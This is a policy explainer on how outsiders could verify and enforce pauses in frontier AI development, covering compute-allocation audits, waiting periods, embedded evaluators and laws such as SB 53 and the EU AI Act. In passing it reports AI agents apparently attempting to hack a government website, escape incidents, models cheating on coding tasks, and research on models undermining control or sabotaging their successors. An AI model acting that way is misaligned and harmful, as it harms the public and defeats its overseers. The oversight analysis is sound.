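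Outsiders could confirm some things, such as the dates of the announcements and that products stayed on sale. They couldn't confirm that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, that its largest run had stayed on hold, or that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. They also had to take the companies' word for which tasks had resumed and whether those tasks met the new requirements. When OpenAI announced its August controls, it hadn't yet published a full technical account of the break-in, so Forlini found it difficult to say whether the controls were adequate.

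OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as outside reviewers, and Anthropic arranged a review by METR. These reviews covered what had gone wrong in the incidents, which is different from checking that a company has stopped training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

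Outsiders have so far been better able to notice an escape than a halt, because an attack on a public website can leave traces they can find, while a training run that doesn't happen leaves none on anyone else's computers. Just before OpenAI announced its September pause, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

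## Showing outsiders that the work has stopped

A company that halts training usually keeps its chips running. OpenAI kept serving ChatGPT during its September halt, and someone watching its data centers from outside would probably have seen little change in the buildings or their power use. Outsiders need to know what the chips are doing to tell whether research has stopped, and so far the companies have largely kept that information private.

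### Three jobs on the same chips

Developers can move the same chips between answering customers, doing safety research and training new models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors could check today or in the near future. The amount is easier to check than the allocation, because only a few companies own enough chips to matter and an inspector can count them. As *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out, if an agreement lets chip owners keep running approved models, inspectors have to worry that the owners are secretly training stronger ones.

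Even an inspector who could see every job would have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable. If a team finds out why a model cheats on programming tasks and fixes the problem, the model becomes both more honest and better at programming. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that most research will mix the two in this way. The company also knows much more about its own work than a regulator does.

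A very strict halt avoids both problems. The government could require a company to use its compute only to serve customers and leave the rest idle, so that nobody has to judge which research is harmless. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap. Employees could still work out how to run existing models more cheaply, but the halt would stop the small experiments that Northfield's clause allows as evidence for a restart. If a halt allows some research, outsiders need a way to tell how much is happening and what kind.

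### Accounting for every chip

The most detailed proposal for showing outsiders that the work has stopped is verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports what it uses its chips for and an outside auditor checks the report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company would do this.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the hours used. For a research job, the log also includes the owner, the code and the datasets. For a job that runs a model to produce output, it includes the model, the amount of text and, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it, the text itself. If an AI agent started a research job, or the job started other jobs, the entry links to that agent or those jobs so that an auditor can trace a chain of work back to its start.

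Next, the company uses AI models and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or something else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training itself, and the internal use of models for any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with the permitted compute.

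The company then has to weight the hours, because a new chip may do several times as much work as an old one. Suppose it uses 100,000 hours on new chips for research and 300,000 hours on old chips for customers. By raw hours, research takes 25 percent of the compute. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one, research takes half. The company converts all its chip hours into hours on one standard chip and publishes the conversion rates. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new equipment that it hasn't started using.

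Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third party verifies them. The report explains the method, lists any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimates the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction $f$ of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears among $n$ is

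$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A sample of 30 projects has a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project if a tenth of the compute is misclassified, but only a 45 percent chance if a fiftieth is. Six reports, each with a fresh sample, would raise the 45 percent chance to 97 percent. Readers could still miss a misclassified project if its description is misleading, so the auditor has to check the descriptions against the logs.

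*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an auditor has to determine whether the chips they can see do what the company reports, and whether the company uses any chips they can't see. An error on either question makes the published percentages wrong.

### From 64 percent to 19

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an invented company. In a post presenting the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show what its compute might look like after a slowdown:

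| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures of 64 and 19 percent are examples, and the second column is one setting of a slider on the proposal's website that runs from faster to slower. If capabilities work also includes customer use that feeds back into training, its share falls from 66 percent to about 20. The company doesn't have to switch off any chips, and customers get more than twice as much compute as before. It's unclear whether they would pay for all of it.

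Larsen and Dean also estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI does so much of the research on its successors that progress accelerates sharply. They call the estimate rough, and they don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

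An estimate like this depends partly on how the permitted compute is used. When the AI Futures Project modelled a similar policy in August, it assumed that 70 percent of compute would go to serving customers, 25 percent to published safety research, and 5 percent to capabilities. It also assumed that the safety research would produce as much capability progress as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities. In the model, the restriction began once AI had fully automated software engineering.

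The estimate also depends on how much researchers need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labor, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute. If compute falls from 66 percent of the total to 15 percent and labor stays the same, progress slows to about 51 percent of its earlier speed. But AI labor also runs on chips, so if all the labor were AI and shrank in proportion to compute, progress would slow to 23 percent. At half speed, a year's work takes two years, so a one-year delay is plausible if the explosion was otherwise about a year away.

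Researchers disagree about how much compute constrains AI progress. METR had attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that companies also give researchers more compute as they become more productive, and that AI explains less than half of the acceleration after allowing for this. That argument favors rules that restrict research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. The model excludes by assumption an explosion driven by software alone, the case many supporters of a cap fear most.

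Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful about how much compute caps can achieve on their own. Barnett examined 36 improvements in pretraining methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the requirement did double every year. A cap looks most useful if future improvements keep needing larger experiments.

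A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, a company that cut research from 66 percent to 15 would be using as much research compute as before in a little over two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests two limits that wouldn't have this problem, either 10 percent of what the company was spending on compute at the end of 2026 or zero.

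### How wrong the report could be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had agreed to slow down would be under great pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure. This forecast depends on companies accepting the proposed measures and on the measures working as intended.

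If the error means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15 percent might be using anything from 9 to 21. An auditor might therefore be able to confirm that a company had cut its research drastically, but not that it had stopped. A company that reports zero could still be using 6 percent, about a tenth of what it used before. By Greenblatt's formula, that would still allow research at roughly a third of its old speed if labor were unchanged.

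Errors can come from unlogged compute and from disagreement about what counts as capabilities work. Auditors can reduce the first problem by comparing the logs with an inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones. The second may be harder, since honest people will disagree about some projects, and a company's staff have reasons to see their own work as harmless. Dean and Larsen warn that a report can be misleading even if nobody lies. They also worry about deception by executives and about employees who hide work from leadership.

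One proposal is to penalize false reports. A company could first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, and later move it into financial filings or another channel with real liability. The chief executive and the board would then want to be very sure of the numbers, and would probably check them extensively themselves.

The AI Futures Project would deal with mixed research differently, by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. But researchers might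 avoid using their best models and methods in work they have to publish, which would make their findings less useful. The group would set the minimum at about 5 percent at first and raise it if the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

A waiting period restricts a particular model instead of the total amount of research. The company can finish training the model, test it and perhaps sell it, but can't use it to improve future models until a fixed time has passed. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would try this as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for capabilities research. He proposed that legislation start with 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

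A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people some time to study a model before it starts shaping the next one. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, while at the far end a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it. The waiting periods would then add

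$$6 \times 14 = 84 \text{ days}$$

This assumes that no progress happens during the wait, and that researchers don't build up ideas they can use as soon as it ends. Häggström considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic, and adds that six generations may be a gross overestimate. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period without assurance that competitors will do the same.

Anthropic's research won't stop during the 14 days, because employees can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research $k$ times as fast, waiting $W$ days for it costs about

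$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days of progress. With a model that doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs seven days, or 42 over six generations. With one that makes research 20 percent faster, it costs just over two days, or two weeks over six generations. A waiting period therefore has little effect while models help only a little, and more when they help a great deal.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, views the proposal more favorably. His model predicts that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the acceleration, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume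 that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. He would prefer a longer wait but thinks 14 days is worth having, partly because the company gets to practice.

In the same model, Anthropic's better-known sacrifice, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In his earlier post on compute disclosure, he shares Zach Stein-Perlman's worry that better methods accumulate when a company delays only its training runs.

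Outsiders can't yet check the 14-day wait. They don't know when a private model finished training, which models Anthropic considers an advance on the frontier, or when its researchers first used one. Anthropic could publish these dates for each model after the wait ends. An auditor would still need logs, much like those for compute disclosure, to check that nobody used the model for capabilities research in between.

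### Caps compared with waiting periods

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) compares a cap on research compute with two ways of restricting the models that do the research. Under a lag, researchers may use only models at least a certain age, or no more capable than models of that age. Under a freeze, they may use no model above a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's waiting period is a very short lag. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a lag of nine months, and Westover suggests six months as a stopgap.

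| | Cap on research compute | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate effect** | Slows research on the first day | A short wait has no effect until the next model is ready |
| **Lasting effect** | Gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak | Has more effect as models do more of the research |
| **Checking** | Auditors must account for all chips and classify the research | Auditors must account for all chips and find any research that uses a restricted model |
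| **Cost** | A large cut in research, partly offset by sales | Researchers do without their best model for a time |

Lifland and Dean rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would use both, to get the immediate slowdown of a cap and the longer-term benefits of a lag. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

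The best argument for waiting periods is that their effect lasts. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap adds most of its delay while capability is still relatively low, although extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. A long waiting period also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The public may also get to use a model before the company's researchers do, giving outsiders a chance to notice what it can do. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to oppose a waiting period, since they would expect it to slow research very little.

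Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also prefers to restrict internal deployment. Lifland and Dean report that he mostly has in mind a system in which a risk assessment determines whether a company may use a model internally. This is attractive because a company should stop using a model that seems likely to sabotage research, whereas a 15 percent cap would let the model keep working with less compute.

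The difficulty is that someone has to judge the risk correctly. Like Stein-Perlman, Westover doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, and expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve models that they should block. A company could then carry on as before with official approval. He adds that others will find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous, whereas slowing down now shows that the company is serious. A fixed cap or wait doesn't require anyone to judge the risk, but it will sometimes delay a harmless model and sometimes allow a dangerous one to be released on schedule.

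Both measures require accounting for chips. Lifland points out that to enforce a waiting period, auditors have to know which models the company is running on all its machines, and separate customers' use from the company's own. They don't need to know precisely what share of compute goes to research, so small errors in the accounts may matter less for a waiting period than for a cap. But they still have to decide whether each use of the model counts as capabilities research. Exceptions for safety work and monitoring make this harder, but without them the company couldn't use its best model for the research that most needs it.

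The drawbacks of a cap depend on how the compute would otherwise be used. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist, models a company that can take extra compute for safety research either from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it early from customers cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a pessimistic version of the model, and from 25 to 14 percent in a more optimistic one. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that extra safety research could bring much of the benefit even if capabilities arrive on the same dates. But Gan's model includes a deadline for every stage of capability, so it rules out a long halt by assumption and can't show how much one would help.

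### Checks for countries that don't trust each other

The audits described so far rely on law. An American company that deceived its auditor might face prosecution, and an employee who knew could report it. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties are harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might suffice to verify how a company uses its compute, though it would prefer to have auditors with extensive access as well. The United States and China could not rely on each other's employees and courts in this way.

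Research on international agreements therefore focuses on evidence that holds up even if the owner of the chips wants to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, wouldn't be enough in such a setting. This is a serious limitation of compute disclosure, which mainly produces totals.

The design in the system overview starts with network taps, devices that record the data passing between the chips. A special computing environment analyzes the recordings and produces a report in a format both countries have agreed on. The inspecting country needs the report to be accurate, and the inspected country needs the environment to reveal nothing else. Neither has to trust the other's digital equipment, because the system repeats computations and compares the results. The only parts both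 countries have to trust are analog components simple enough to inspect, and physical monitoring guards against tampering. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, may replace the repeated computations if they become practical.

Companies could use some of these ideas in domestic audits, so that fewer people see customers' data and trade secrets. But the equipment needs to be developed and tested. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, with prize competitions, shared test hardware and eventually a data center that inspectors could verify completely. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, countries that wanted to pause quickly might have to shut down most of their AI chips.

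A single company could start sooner by logging its computing jobs, letting an auditor compare the logs with its chip inventory, and publishing the approximate share of compute that goes to each use. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it divides its compute, so it would mainly need to add a regular schedule and an outside check. During a halt, a company could move most of its research chips to serving customers, so the auditor would have fewer research projects to classify.

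Waiting periods may be the easiest to start with. OpenAI's Control Room already tracks research jobs and blocks stopped jobs from using models. A similar system could block every capabilities job from using a new model for the model's first 14 days, and record the requests. An auditor could submit a forbidden job to test whether the system blocks it.

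## Who can make a developer stop

An auditor who finds a company training during a halt still needs somebody to make the company stop. Companies ordered all the halts of 2026, and no outsider appears to have had a say in them. A company's officers and directors can act fastest, but they are the least independent. Evaluators who work at a company by invitation can publish what they find but can't give orders. Some laws punish broken promises, and a few let a public authority take a model off the market.

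### Officers, directors and staff

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. They can see all the evidence and could halt a training run the same day. If they let a run continue against the policy, the only penalty is whatever the board decides to impose.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with firmer powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. The attorneys general would therefore have grounds to object if OpenAI abolished the committee. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee played any part in the halts of August and September.

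A board can also dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and replace most of the directors. Although the dispute wasn't about a capability limit, it suggests that directors who want to halt a valuable model need the support of staff and investors.

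Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make the board less dependent on investors. The trustees own no shares, and under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. But they can't order a halt themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to order one, and a training run could finish in the meantime. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the Trust stopping a model.

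Employees may know about a breach before the directors do. Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's AI safety law. The developers must also offer an anonymous channel for such reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices that a run that should have been halted is still going may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

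Employees can also resign in protest. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI lost an internal critic and kept releasing models. A mass walkout could probably stop a training run, but the only employee revolt on that scale aimed to reinstate a chief executive. The threat of a walkout will also weaken as AI models do more of the research.

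### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei considers this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to it in September without waiting for its rivals.

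In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include knowing how tests can go wrong and owning no shares in the company.

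Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the new terms (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). This is a clear improvement on the earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic can still make METR remove confidential information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on what it removed. For its November assessment of research speed, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

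Access like this matters most when tests can no longer show the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 from outside Anthropic, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. Relying partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By the autumn, METR's staff could interview Anthropic's researchers and look at internal data themselves.

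An evaluator that can publish its findings still can't force a developer to stop. When METR reported that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, nobody was required to act. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later and then delayed its next pretraining run, but METR could not have required either decision.

Amodei cites a precedent in the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The supervisors' agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but METR can't order an AI developer to stop. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts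 some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about authority. Gyges also wrote that the arrangement looked like an attempt to evade oversight, but that claim is harder to defend now that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. Social ties could still influence close calls, and such ties are hard to avoid because few organizations can do this work.

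### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

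METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine the measures that control them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

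Apollo's terms show how a company can limit a report it can't veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a halted run had secretly continued. If OpenAI declined to attest to this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how the lack of attestation limited its conclusions.

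By 4 December, Apollo was already complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An agreement on embedded evaluators should therefore require a company that withholds access an evaluator needs to act as though the evaluator had found a problem.

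### The White House accord

The US government has also asked companies for voluntary promises. On 29 September, while OpenAI's second halt was still in force, six companies signed an accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

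The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into regulation. Until it does, a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

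The accord may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its evaluators, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

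| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Publishing a framework** | Required | Required | Full text to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| **Following it** | Required | Required | Signatories of the Code promise to |
| **Revising it** | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Much as in California | Send each update to the AI Office with a changelog |
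| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| **Power to withdraw a model** | No | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it carries on when its framework requires a halt, or if it makes materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. But SB 53 doesn't require a framework to include a halt, and it sets no level at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release. It mainly requires companies to be honest about rules they wrote themselves, and New York's law does much the same.

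What California can enforce therefore depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model in its *Preparedness Framework*. For SB 53, however, it has designated a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it says the older document includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. In the newer document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The passage on accepting risk doesn't repeat the promise to "halt further development", so California may be unable to enforce OpenAI's best-known commitment to stop. Anthropic also keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

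The fines are small for companies of this size. If Northfield, the invented developer, earned $20 million a day, California's largest penalty for one violation would equal 72 minutes of revenue. The EU's 3 percent fine equals about 11 days of revenue for any company. A developer that expected to gain more than this by continuing could treat the fine as a business cost, especially if it thought regulators probably wouldn't notice. But prosecutors might count several violations, and customers might leave a company that had lied about safety.

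No one appears to have used SB 53 to stop a model. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards didn't apply to this model. Vague promises are hard to enforce even when the law requires companies to keep them, because the attorney general must establish what a company promised before showing that it broke the promise.

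### A justification or a list of changes

SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time. The company then has 30 days to publish any material change and its justification, so the public may find out only afterward. Northfield could apparently delete its halt clause on 1 March, restart training on 2 March, and disclose and justify the deletion on 31 March.

Zhu argues that it is a mistake to ask for a justification, because it can give the reasons a framework changed without establishing what changed. Northfield could publish two sincere pages on advances in testing and never mention that a bad result no longer stops training. If it had to list every changed commitment, it would have to include the dropped halt, and a regulator could check the list against the old and new versions of the framework. Zhu found that companies' own accounts fail to identify most of their material changes,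 which suggests that requiring a list would make a real difference.

The EU Code's changelog comes closer, since it must describe how the framework has changed as well as why. But Zhu points out that neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to identify each changed commitment. SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification" and applies the phrase to the framework as a whole, so a company could call a revision immaterial even if it weakened one important commitment.

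A list of changes to a company's promises can't stop a training run by itself, but it would help a prosecutor or judge who can. They need to know which promise was in force on the day the company allegedly broke it.

### The power to block a model

Of these three regimes, only the EU's lets a public authority take a model off the market. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

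A withdrawal order would apply to the European market, so the developer could keep running the model in the United States and use it to build a stronger one. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter have also promised not to proceed with development while the risk is unacceptable, but each company decides what "acceptable" means.

American legislators have twice passed a ban on unsafe AI releases, but neither ban became law. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025, but amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it.

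Anthropic now supports a federal power of this kind. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that transparency laws were not enough and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Anthropic suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent companies from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wants civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers.

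Some proposals require the government to test a model but don't let it stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one such framework, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, must evaluate models before release. If the Center misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed Center would let models through without a finished evaluation. The paper adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

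### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation with five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
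- **Testing.** Government agencies or organizations they license would test frontier models. The government could block the release, internal deployment or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A rule such as a waiting period would prevent fully automated self-improvement.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

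The power to block training goes further than existing laws, since it would let the government stop a model before the company could use it for research. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The process would also need a rule for who bears the burden of proof when test results are unclear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the premise that careful work can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's idea of the best safety practice "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued over harm it causes. He thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, which is too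 late if the harm is a catastrophe.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of their inaction. Even so, a federal power to stop training seems unlikely before 2029 unless the president changes his mind.

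### Asking a court to order a halt

A court could order a developer to stop without new legislation. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

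Under those laws a judge can order a company to stop a practice, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. This would be the strongest halt available in the United States today, but the plaintiffs have a difficult case. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff time to oppose it. The judge would also have to accept that building stronger models is unfair, even though no statute forbids it.

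If the plaintiffs won, the court would have to write a halt clause that defines "the most advanced models", lists the work that must stop, and states what the companies must show before restarting. Judges don't have staff who run capability tests, so they would probably have to rely on the two sides' experts or appoint a neutral one. The suit doesn't appear to have halted any work so far.

### Fixing a threshold in law

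Binding rules can also make a bad threshold hard to change. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. The compute thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act support his objection, since many of the strongest models now fall below them. A capability test written into law could become outdated just as easily. Companies might then have to keep running a test that every new model passes while legislators spent years agreeing on a replacement.

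But a law can specify who decides, by what date, and what happens next, and leave the number to an agency. The EU has partly done this. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without going through the full legislative process, and can apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. California's approach is slower. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

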